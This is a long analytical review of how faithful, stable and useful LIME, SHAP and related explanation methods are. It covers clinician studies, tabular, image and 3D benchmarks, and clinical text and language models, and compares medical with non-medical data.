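*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians spot a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each assessed the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

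In the study described in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap of the chest radiograph. The article doesn't name the method that produced the heatmap, so the result can't count as a test of LIME or SHAP.

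| Change from a baseline accuracy of about 73% | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they used a biased model. Adding heatmaps recovered about 2 of those points, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Yet the heatmaps did show the fault in the model biased by age, by highlighting signs of low bone density outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

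Clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points with the heatmaps and by more without them, so the explanations failed to prevent the loss but weren't shown to cause it. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which cites the 9.1-point loss as evidence that transparency itself can be counterproductive.

Explanations helped readers spot the faulty classifier in the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, but those readers knew machine learning and were asked to judge the classifier. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient, and a highlighted bone could look like one odd detail among the symptoms, laboratory results and images.

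### Studies of SHAP and treatment decisions in 2026

Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, gave physicians a tool that predicts how patients with advanced lung cancer will do on immunotherapy and explains its predictions with SHAP. Twenty physicians made 200 assessments, and their accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65 when they used the tool. Both lung cancer specialists and other physicians improved.

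No group saw the predictions without SHAP, so some or all of the gain could have come from the predictions rather than the explanations. The same systematic review covers a study of 35 neurosurgeons that did include this comparison. Their accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a network's prediction. It rose to only 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, and that further increase was not significant.

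The tool also used logistic regression and a survival model instead of a neural network. Of the 100 patients in the usability study, 80 came from the test set on which those models did well. For survival at two years, the model ranked a survivor above a non-survivor 74% of the time in that set but 60% in patients from Chicago, whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Doctors who accepted the tool's advice just as often in Chicago would probably gain less.

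*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that recommends insulin doses. The system explains its recommendations with the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index, a relative of SHAP that gives credit to pairs of features as well as single ones. With the system's help, junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately. Senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, but both groups became more confident.

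To make the explanations agree with medical knowledge, He and colleagues had three experts review them and added penalties to the regression that computes the attributions until the experts were satisfied. This makes the explanations more plausible but can make them less faithful to the network. If the network used blood glucose in a way that made no medical sense, the penalties would tend to hide this.

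### Who gains from explanations

The insulin study fits a pattern in which readers with less expertise gain more. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that physicians who were not experts in the task benefited considerably from correct AI advice with explanations.

The same readers may be more vulnerable when the advice is wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin disease. Explanations made lay participants more likely to follow the model uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. A hospital that gives explanations mainly to junior staff could therefore benefit most from a good model but also be harmed most by a faulty one.

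Two studies of melanoma diagnosis don't fit the pattern. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that AI predictions made dermatologists more accurate, but that explanations added no significant improvement overall. The most experienced dermatologists gained most from the explanations. A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that explanations raised overall accuracy slightly, from 84.0% to 86.3% in the part of the study that used a dedicated eye-tracking device. But among 61 dermatologists, the gain was unrelated to experience. All the participants were dermatologists, so differences in experience within one specialty may matter less than the difference between a specialist and an outsider.

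### False reassurance or a useful check

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods can't support decisions about individual patients. A doctor who sees a highlighted area has to guess whether the network used it for a sensible reason, and tends to assume it did. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" because an after-the-fact explanation can give people the false impression that they understand the model better, according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

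Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, both at the hospital that developed a model and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use. The pneumonia experiment supports both recommendations. The clinicians didn't recognise the bias from the heatmaps, but comparing the model's predictions with the true diagnoses of patients over 80 would probably have revealed it.

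Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals can have both validation and explanations. They accept that readers misuse explanations, but compare this to researchers' misuse of p-values, where the remedy is better training, not abandoning significance tests. They see explanations as one more piece of information to discuss alongside test results and scans, which often conflict too. Developers could use explanations to discard a clinically implausible model before starting an expensive trial.

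How well a doctor can check an explanation depends partly on the form of the data. Highlighting a kidney in a scan doesn't show whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. In a patient record, each feature has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that a prediction rests on BMI and glucose can consider whether that makes sense. If it doesn't, the doctor can reject the prediction and report the problem, which may affect many patients.

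This check depends on the attributions being faithful, because a doctor could otherwise reject a good prediction over a feature the network barely used. The reasons given for wrong predictions must also look wrong, and on chest radiographs they often didn't. Even when the reason did look wrong, as with the bones in the pneumonia experiment, clinicians often failed to act on it. That experiment used images, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better with a list of named features. A direct test of Cinà and colleagues' argument would repeat it with patient records and a model that is sometimes biased, giving one group predictions alone and another predictions with SHAP.

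## The same tests on medical and non-medical data

Most of the medical studies tested LIME and SHAP on one kind of data. Comparing such a study with one on loan applications doesn't show whether medical data makes a difference, because the networks, settings and measures usually differ too. A fairer comparison keeps the procedure the same and changes only the data. Two large benchmarks come close to this, one for tables and one for images and 3D data.

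### LIME and SHAP on seven tables

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) ran the same tests on seven real data sets in *OpenXAI*. Two concern health: the Pima diabetes data and the Framingham Heart Study. Three concern credit: German Credit, HELOC (applications for credit secured on a home) and Give Me Some Credit. The other two are Adult Income, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and COMPAS, which contains the criminal records of defendants in US courts.

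The researchers trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units on each table and explained its predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. They also included a baseline that assigned importance at random.

Their main test of faithfulness on the neural networks resembles a deletion test, but it nudges the top features instead of removing them. The score is called the prediction gap on important features (PGI):

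$$\text{PGI}(x,k) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\bigr]$$

Here x′ is the input x with a little random noise added to the k features that the explanation ranks highest. The researchers summarise the result over all values of k, and a higher score is better.

| Data | Field | Records | Network's accuracy | PGI, random | PGI, LIME | PGI, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | health | 768 | 78% | 0.034 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
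| Framingham | health | 3,658 | 81% | 0.047 | 0.088 | 0.073 |
| German Credit | credit | 1,000 | 62% | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| HELOC | credit | 9,871 | 74% | 0.042 | 0.081 | 0.044 |
| Give Me Some Credit | credit | 102,209 | 93% | 0.026 | 0.101 | 0.053 |
| Adult Income | income | 45,222 | 85% | 0.069 | 0.230 | 0.068 |
| COMPAS | justice | 6,172 | 85% | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.072 |

LIME scored higher than SHAP on both health datasets and on four of the five non-medical ones. SHAP scored higher on German Credit, but the 0.007 gap could be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of 0.004.

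LIME's lead over SHAP carried over to non-medical data more consistently than the size of that lead. SHAP reached 76% of LIME's score on Pima and 83% on Framingham, both medical datasets. On the non-medical datasets, it reached a similar 80% on COMPAS but only 54% on HELOC, and it did no better than the random baseline on Adult Income.

The results on the two health tables fall inside the range of the other five, and the credit tables differ more from each other than the health tables do from COMPAS. Two health tables are too few to rule out a small difference. The Pima result is the less certain of the two, because the software's default split would set aside only a fifth of the records, about 154 people, for testing.

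### Why LIME did better on almost every table

Most of LIME's advantage comes from the test itself. When the noise is small, adding it to a feature changes the network's score by roughly the noise times the slope for that feature, so an explanation does well if it ranks the features with the steepest slopes first. This favors LIME over SHAP, because LIME estimates slopes when its perturbations stay close to the input.

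Suppose a model's score is 0.5 times glucose plus 0.3 times BMI, with both features scaled from 0 to 1. The average patient has a glucose of 0.5 and a BMI of 0.2. One patient also has a glucose of 0.5 but has a BMI of 0.8.

| | Glucose | BMI | Ranked first | PGI for the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.5 | 0.3 | glucose | 0.040 |
| SHAP | 0 | 0.18 | BMI | 0.024 |

The last column uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as Agarwal and colleagues did. SHAP scores lower, although its answer is correct by its own definition. This patient's glucose is average, so it can't explain why her score differs from the average.

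The results for the other methods in the benchmark fit this account. The plain gradient, which is the network's slope at the patient's values, scored within 0.001 of LIME on all seven tables. The settings also matched the test to LIME, because LIME drew its perturbations with noise of the same size as the test's.

The reference SHAP used may have lowered its scores further. Agarwal and colleagues list no background data among SHAP's settings. On most tables, SHAP scored close to a method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value. SHAP would return that same product for a nearly linear model if its reference were zero. Because the researchers scaled each feature to make its lowest value zero, that reference would compare every person with someone who has the lowest value of every feature, and no real applicant or patient does.

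The researchers also used LIME and SHAP to explain logistic regressions and compared the explanations with the models' coefficients. LIME's ranking of the features correlated with the coefficients at 0.87 or higher on every real table. SHAP's correlation was −0.05 on Pima, 0.21 on Framingham, and between −0.05 and 0.32 on the other tables. Carmichael and Scheirer had found almost the reverse on their additive models, where SHAP was close to perfect. The results differ because Carmichael and Scheirer compared the explanations with each feature's contribution rather than its slope.

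LIME's advantage in this test should therefore appear in both hospitals and banks when the question is which small changes would move the score. The test result is not a reason for either to prefer LIME for explaining how a person differs from the average.

### Stability on health records, income and wine

Agarwal and colleagues also moved each input very slightly and measured the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the network's first hidden layer. They report this ratio on a logarithmic scale, where lower values mean more stable explanations. SHAP was much more stable than LIME on Framingham (16.4 against 26.5) and COMPAS (10.4 against 15.1), but LIME was more stable on Adult Income (9.7 against 12.0). On the other four tables, including Pima, the two methods differed by less than 0.7.

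So the more stable method varied from table to table, and the variation didn't depend on whether the data were medical. Both methods did badly on every table. On the four tables where they nearly tied, they scored only about one or two points better than random importance values. Integrated gradients scored between 1.9 and 3.3 on all seven tables.

LIME scores 26.5 on Framingham, far worse than the random baseline's 11.2, which seems impossible for a method that uses the network at all. This is probably because the measure divides by the size of the original attributions, so a few patients with attributions close to zero could dominate the average.

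Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, repeated part of this comparison with a different measure. They trained a neural network on each of five tables and made altered copies of each test case by moving it slightly towards other typical cases in the data, which keeps the copies closer to real records than adding random noise would. They then averaged the rank correlation between the original's explanation and those of the copies that the network put in the same class. A score of 100 means the order of the features never changed.

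| Data | Features | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 15 | 56 | 17 | 98 |
| White wine | 9 | 54 | 36 | 93 |
| Bank marketing | 14 | 33 | 10 | 79 |
| HELOC | 16 | 23 | 9 | 84 |
| Adult Income | 12 | 18 | 14 | 85 |

Only the cancer data are medical. They contain 568 cases and appear to come from the Wisconsin table that Sathyan and colleagues used. Vascotto and colleagues removed the most strongly correlated features. DeepLIFT, which Deep SHAP builds on, involves no random sampling.

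LIME was about as stable on the wine data as on the cancer data, and SHAP was more stable on the wine data. These are the only two of the five datasets without categorical features such as marital status, so the type of feature could account for LIME's higher scores on them, but five datasets are too few to tell. The cancer result is also less precise because it comes from 50 test cases.

The two studies share the Adult Income and HELOC tables. LIME was more stable than SHAP on both tables in both studies, though only narrowly on HELOC in the earlier one. Results on medical tables were mixed. LIME was more stable on the cancer data, as it was for the heart disease network of Corrales and colleagues, but SHAP was more stable on Framingham.

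Vascotto and colleagues conclude that both methods are too unstable to use and leave them out of their main analysis. Their results don't support so strong a conclusion, because they report neither the number of perturbations nor the background data, and they don't say how much the explanations changed when the input stayed the same. LIME might have scored considerably higher with more perturbations. The result also concerns only stability, so it doesn't show that DeepLIFT was more faithful.

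### Retinal scans, photographs and satellite pictures

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tested 17 methods on three modalities with a benchmark called LATEC. They used three data sets per modality and three networks per data set, two convolutional and one transformer. Some methods run only on certain networks or modalities, which leaves 378 combinations of data set, network and method. The researchers scored each with 20 metrics, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six measure stability, which the researchers call robustness, and three measure complexity.

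The images are satellite pictures, retinal scans and everyday photographs from ImageNet. The volumes are 3D scans of adrenal glands, other organs and blood vessels. The point clouds, which represent a surface as a set of points in space, show faces and everyday objects.

The researchers ranked the methods on each metric, with 1 as the best. The table gives the average rank over the metrics for faithfulness and stability.

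| | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of methods ranked | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Middle rank | 9 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Faithfulness, LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Faithfulness, Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Faithfulness, Deep SHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Stability, LIME | 14.5 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| Stability, Kernel SHAP | 14.5 | 14.5 | 9.0 |

LIME's faithfulness was among the worst on images, average on volumes and the best of all the methods on point clouds. Its stability was poor on all three. Whether a finding about a method carries over to new data can therefore depend on which property was tested.

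All the volumes are medical and none of the point clouds are, but the two also differ in the form of the data, the networks and the way LIME runs, so this comparison can't show that medicine explains these differences. For images and volumes, LIME used the Lasso and grouped pixels into blocks. For point clouds, it used a different kind of regression and treated each point as a separate feature.

The three sets of images allow a better comparison, because the same types of network classify retinal scans, photographs and satellite pictures. Klein and colleagues found only minor differences in the methods' average ranks between data sets of the same modality. They conclude that a choice of method usually carries over to another data set if the two are not too different in size and character. On this evidence, a method that ranks well on photographs will probably rank well on retinal scans too.

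But the benchmark compares only how the methods rank on each data set. If every method were half as faithful on retinal scans as on photographs, the ranks would be the same. The researchers normalised the scores within each data set before ranking, and they acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't measure how faithful any method is in absolute terms. A hospital could use it to choose which method to try first, but not to judge whether that method is good enough.

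The researchers also changed a metric's settings for a data set when the metric gave every method nearly the same score or its scores were otherwise unusable. One stability metric adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the photographs and satellite pictures but 0.0002 to the retinal scans. An insertion test starts from a blurred image, with a blur width of 5 for the photographs, 40 for the satellite pictures and 120 for the retinal scans. Similar ranks after these changes are reassuring about the methods, but the changes also show that researchers can't simply reuse a metric's photograph settings on medical scans.

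### Ten perturbations per explanation

LATEC put LIME and Kernel SHAP at a serious disadvantage by allowing each method only ten perturbations per explanation. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 for LIME on chest radiographs.

LATEC divides an image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 blocks. LIME therefore had to estimate 196 attributions from ten scores. Many different sets of attributions fit ten scores equally well, and the Lasso penalty determines which set LIME returns. With so few scores, most of the blocks that affect the network's output can end up with an attribution of zero.

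The low ranks on images are therefore weak evidence of how LIME or Kernel SHAP would perform with normal settings. Klein and colleagues advise against both methods for complex, high-dimensional data, but their results can't show whether the low ranks come from the methods themselves or from using so few perturbations. They checked whether other settings would change the results for only three of the top methods, which didn't include LIME or Kernel SHAP.

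LIME's first place on point clouds is just as hard to interpret. Most of these inputs had 1,024 points, so ten perturbations covered them even less well. Ranks are relative, so LIME may have come first because the other methods did badly.

In the table for volumes, three of the faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods in the same order, although the researchers chose one of the three because it corrects weaknesses of the other two. LIME comes third on each of them. If these three metrics count only once, LIME's average rank worsens from 8.8 to 10.1, which is below the middle.

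SHAP methods also ranked differently from one another. Deep SHAP ranked about ten places higher than Kernel SHAP for faithfulness on images, although both aim to estimate Shapley values. Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients, another SHAP estimator, as the first method to try, and say it consistently ranked among the best for faithfulness and stability. Their table doesn't fully support this. On point clouds, its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly below the middle, and it came last of the 11 methods they ranked on the convolutional networks. A result for one SHAP estimator may therefore not carry over to another, even on the same data.

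### How much the metrics disagree

A method's rank could change from near the top to the bottom depending on the metric. On volumes, LIME ranked fifth in a test that replaces important parts of the scan with a noisy estimate, but 17th and last in a test that removes whole regions step by step. Both tests are meant to measure faithfulness, so a study that used only one would have reached a clear but misleading conclusion.

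If the metrics had ranked 17 methods at random, a method's ranks would have had a standard deviation of about 4.9. For faithfulness on volumes, the average standard deviation was between 3.2 and 3.6, depending on the data set, so the metrics agreed only moderately more than they would have by chance.

The metrics disagreed about as much on every data set and network, including the medical ones. The amount of disagreement depended much more on the explanation method. The metrics mostly agreed about Kernel SHAP, expected gradients and Deep SHAP. For occlusion, which slides a grey patch over the image and records the fall in the score, they agreed better than chance in only about 27% of cases.

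Some of the disagreement arises because a test can favor a method that works in a similar way. Occlusion, which works by masking regions, ranked third in an image test that removes square regions but 16th in one that removes small sets of pixels. Similarly, a test that used LIME's own kind of noise favored LIME on tabular data.

Averaging many metrics doesn't solve this by itself. Metrics that work in similar ways tend to give similar ranks, so a study that includes three versions of a deletion test in effect gives that test triple weight. Klein and colleagues recommend reporting both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. It would also help to choose a metric that fits the question. If a doctor wants to know which region the network depends on, a test that removes regions fits better than one that removes scattered pixels.

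### The disagreement problem

Explanation methods can also disagree about a single prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about this. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Almost none compared the numbers, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values mean different things.

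The researchers turned these answers into measures of agreement. Suppose one explanation of a diabetes prediction lists glucose, BMI and age as its top three features, all raising the risk. Another lists glucose, age and blood pressure, with glucose lowering the risk and the other two raising it.

| Measure | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | in both top threes | glucose and age, 2/3 |
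| Rank agreement | also in the same position | glucose, 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | in both, with the same sign | age, 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | same position and same sign | none, 0 |

The researchers applied the measures to COMPAS, German Credit, news articles and photographs. None of these data are medical, so disagreement between explanation methods isn't limited to medicine. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. They disagreed strongly on the news text. They also tended to disagree at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regressions.

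Part of the difference between the tables comes from their number of features. If two explanations order the features at random, the probability that a given feature lands in the same position in both is 1/7 on COMPAS, which has seven features, and 1/20 on German Credit, which has 20. Chance can also inflate the overlap among the top features. Two random lists of five features out of seven share 71% of them on average. A medical study that reports agreement on the top features of a table with few features needs to give this baseline.

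On the photographs tested by Krishna and colleagues, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On the mammograms of Rafferty and colleagues, the correlation between the two methods' rankings of the pixels was only 0.15. This gap may come from how the studies set up the methods rather than from the type of image. Krishna and colleagues gave both methods the same regions, taken from outlines of the objects in each picture, while Rafferty and colleagues used different regions for each method. Two methods that score different regions can't rank the pixels in the same order, even if they agree about which parts of the image matter. Krishna and colleagues also increased the number of perturbations until the explanations stopped changing, or used far more than earlier work recommended, which removes much of the random variation. To find out whether mammograms are different,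 researchers would have to repeat the mammogram test with shared regions and more perturbations.

The interviews and experiments don't show which explanation a person should believe when two conflict. In another survey, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with or study machine learning. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Agreement between two explanations wouldn't prove either one right. On Adult Income, for example, SHAP and the method that multiplies slopes by values had almost the same PGI, which was about as bad as that of random importance values.

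### What has to match

Every test of LIME or SHAP is run under specific conditions, and the data set is only one of them. Whether the result applies elsewhere depends on which of these conditions the new case shares.

| What a study fixes | Evidence that it matters | When it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Network | On the breast cancer table, LIME ranked features better than SHAP for a neural network and worse for an explainable boosting machine | for any claim about faithfulness or stability |
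| Modality | LIME's faithfulness rank differed widely between images and point clouds | for any claim about faithfulness or stability |
| Dependence between features | With duplicate features, marginal and conditional SHAP divide the credit differently | when the method or the test changes some features and keeps others |
| Settings | Ten perturbations can't determine 196 attributions | always |
| Metric | LIME came fifth and last on the same scans | always, unless the new metric asks the same question |
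| Purpose | A map can find a lesion well and still hide a fault in the network | when someone uses the result to choose a method |
| Users | Students of machine learning noticed a fault in a classifier, but clinicians were misled by one | for claims about trust or decisions |

The table does not list "medicine" because the subject of the data can affect an explanation only through conditions like these. Dependent features and uniform images are common in medicine, but other fields can have them too. A credit file may record several closely related debts, and a satellite picture of a desert is at least as uniform as a brain scan.

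For the same reason, two medical data sets may have less in common than a medical and a non-medical one. Framingham is a table of 15 features, mostly measurements, and in that respect it is much more like HELOC than like a mammogram. In the study of chest radiographs, the relation between maps and errors changed from one hospital to another, even with the same network and the same task.

A result transfers more safely when researchers know what caused it. LIME's explanations vary between runs because of random sampling, not because of anything about patients, so a bank that uses too few perturbations will see the same variation. LIME's advantage on PGI also has a known cause, since both LIME and the test depend on slopes. But nobody has shown why LIME was more stable than SHAP on the cancer table and less stable on Framingham, so neither result is a good guide to which method will be more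 stable on another table.

### What one failure or one success can prove

A single genuine failure would refute the claim that LIME is faithful for every network and every data set. On the retinopathy data of Qureshi and colleagues, LIME's linear model and the random forest disagreed about the class of almost half the patients. That failure refutes the same claim about models in general, so a bank can't defend its use of LIME by saying that the method is reliable on any model, even though the failure happened in medicine.

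The failure means that the bank needs its own evidence about LIME, not that LIME will fail there. It also has to be a failure of the method rather than of the test, so low overlap with a radiologist's outline, for example, doesn't count. LATEC's results for images refute the claim that LIME works well with ten perturbations, but few people would make that claim.

A more modest claim, that LIME is usually reliable, can survive one failure. To test it, researchers need many data sets, and even a perfect record on a small number leaves a lot of room for doubt. Suppose a method passes a test on n data sets drawn at random from those in use. The highest failure rate p that still fits this record, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

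$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For the seven tables in OpenXAI, p would be 35%, and for the two health tables alone, it would be 78%. The real uncertainty is larger because researchers chose these tables for their popularity rather than at random. Many are also smaller and cleaner than typical hospital or bank records.

A method's success on one medical data set is weak evidence of how it will perform on other data, including other medical data. The evidence is strongest when the network, the form of the data, the settings and the question are all close to those of the new case. Even then, as the tables in OpenXAI show, the same method may do better but by a margin several times larger or smaller.

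A hospital or a bank can avoid most of this reasoning by testing the explanations on its own network. PGI and deletion tests need only the network and some typical records, not diagnoses, expert outlines or repayment histories. Running LIME twice on the same person's record takes even less work. These tests can't show whether doctors or loan officers would make better decisions with the explanations. To find that out, the institution would have to study its own staff and include some cases in which the network is wrong.

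## Clinical text and language models

Every patient in a table has the same features, whereas the features of a clinical note are the words it contains. Explanations of networks that read notes are commonly used in medical coding, where the network assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to a discharge summary. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) describes the goal as a system that also gives text evidence for each code.

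Language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a long drug name or a laboratory value may become several features. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) warn that attributions for fragments may not match anything a person can interpret, especially with numbers.

### Removing words from a sentence

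In text, LIME and most versions of SHAP mask a word by deleting it or replacing it with a blank marker. This often produces text that no doctor would write, much like the impossible nuclei in the breast cancer table. Removing a word can also reverse the meaning of the rest.

Suppose a network reads the phrase "no pneumonia" and returns the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The network returns 0.9 if "pneumonia" appears without "no", and 0.1 otherwise.

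| Words kept | Network's score | SHAP's additive form | LIME's linear model (narrow kernel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "pneumonia" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "no" | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

SHAP gives "pneumonia" a score of 0.4 and "no" a score of −0.4, while LIME gives them 0 and −0.8. As in the two-finding example, neither set of scores shows the interaction between the words, so a doctor who saw "pneumonia" marked as evidence for the disease might wrongly think the network had missed the negation.

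*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately mark both "never" and "fails" as positive.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token that could stand in a position instead of leaving it blank. Each token is weighted by its probability under the model, given the rest of the prompt. This resembles conditional SHAP and gives little weight to replacements that don't fit. But the method covers only one position at a time, and each position requires a pass through the model's whole vocabulary.

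### Turning a generated answer into one number

A classifier returns a score, which LIME and SHAP can divide among the words. A generative language model returns text. Kang and colleagues follow a common solution, which is to keep the model's original answer fixed and measure how likely the model finds that answer after some of the input has gone:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\,(y_t \mid x_S,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

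Here x_S is the input with only the features in S visible, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the original answer. The value is the average log probability of these tokens. If an answer has two tokens and masking a word halves the probability of one of them, the value falls by 0.35. In an answer of 50 tokens, the same change lowers it by only 0.014. Averaging over a long answer can therefore hide a change in the one word that matters, such as the "not" in "do not give aspirin".

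The formula also needs the model's token probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues note that these are easy to get when a model runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. Without them, a researcher can measure how similar the text of the new answer is to the original, but that measure might rate opposite instructions, such as "stop warfarin" and "continue warfarin", as close.

### From 20 tokens to 2,000

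A 20-token sentence has 2²⁰ subsets of tokens, about a million, and trying them all at 100 queries a second would take almost three hours. A clinical note of 2,000 tokens has about 10⁶⁰² subsets, of which Kernel SHAP would try 6,048 by default, according to the rule that Amparore and colleagues give. Just masking each token once on its own would take 2,000 queries.

*TokenSHAP* (2024) deals with this by sampling subsets at random. For LIME, *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* describes using 5,000 to 10,000 masked copies of each text.

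SHAP's partition explainer reduces computation by arranging neighbouring tokens into nested groups and masking whole groups. Zhou and colleagues report that it needed only 86 perturbations for a text of 512 tokens. So few outputs can't determine 512 independent attributions, so many of the values must come from the grouping.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) describes a method that scores whole sentences first, then breaks down only those whose attribution passes a threshold, such as a third of the largest. If a 2,000-token note has 100 sentences of equal length and three pass, the method scores 100 sentences and at most 60 words. But it can miss words whose effects cancel out. In the example, removing the whole phrase "no pneumonia" leaves the score at 0.1, so the phrase would get no attribution and the method would never score its words separately.

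### SHAP on a depression-risk network

*Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* (Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP to explain a network that classifies Reddit posts for signs of depression. The network combines RoBERTa, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, with a component that uses similar posts by other users. The data set's creators labelled its 232,074 posts "suicide" or "non-suicide", largely by the forum they came from. No clinician had diagnosed the writers. The network correctly classified 91.2% of posts by users left out of the training data.

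The researchers trained the network ten times with different random seeds and compared SHAP's values for the 20 most important tokens. The average correlation between runs was 0.94. Unlike rerunning SHAP on one network, this test also varied the network. The result suggests that the ten networks relied on much the same words, which is reassuring because equally accurate models can rank features very differently. However, the comparison covers only the leading tokens. It may also hide variation in single posts, which would have largely averaged out if the researchers added up each token's values over the whole test set, as they did for their list of risk words.

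One test of faithfulness removed the 1, 3, 5 or 10 tokens with the highest SHAP values and measured how far the network's confidence fell. The fall correlated at 0.89 with the sum of the removed tokens' SHAP values.

Part of this correlation is expected because SHAP calculates a token's value from how the score changes when the token is present or absent, and the test also measures how the score changes when words are blanked. If the network added a fixed amount for each word, and SHAP and the test blanked words in the same way, the SHAP values of the blanked words would add up to the fall in the score, and the correlation would be 1. The correlation is lower partly because words interact or repeat each other's information.

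The number of words removed can also raise the correlation if the 0.89 pools results from all four numbers of words. Suppose an explanation gives every word in a post the same value, 0.04, and someone removes words at random.

| Words removed | Sum of attributions | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The explanation doesn't distinguish any word from any other, yet the correlation between the last two columns is 0.998. Both columns increase as more words are removed. A stronger test would remove the same number of words from every post and compare the result with removing that many at random. Karthiga and colleagues report no such comparison.

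They also point out that the leading words, such as "hopeless", "nothing" and "never", fit a well-known theory of depressive thinking. This is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but these words would be common in a forum about suicide whatever else the network had learned. And if SHAP altered only the words of the post being explained, it could not separately measure the contribution of the other users' posts, which the network also uses.

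### LIME on trial reports and general text

The best comparison of medical and general text is an older benchmark, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). It combines seven data sets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. The medical one contains full articles about randomised trials, and the network has to decide whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or had no significant effect. *ERASER* tested LIME but not SHAP.

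The deletion test removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the fall in the predicted answer's probability. The table compares LIME with plain gradients and a random order. The second column gives accuracy for the common-sense questions and F1 for the others.

| Text | Network's performance | Average tokens | LIME | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports (medical) | 0.429 | 4,761 | 0.006 | 0.046 | −0.001 |
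| Yes-or-no questions on Wikipedia | 0.471 | 3,583 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| Film reviews | 0.970 | 774 | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.058 |
| Fact checking | 0.870 | 327 | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.655 | 303 | 0.213 | 0.077 | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.487 | 28 | 0.223 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 16 | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.081 |

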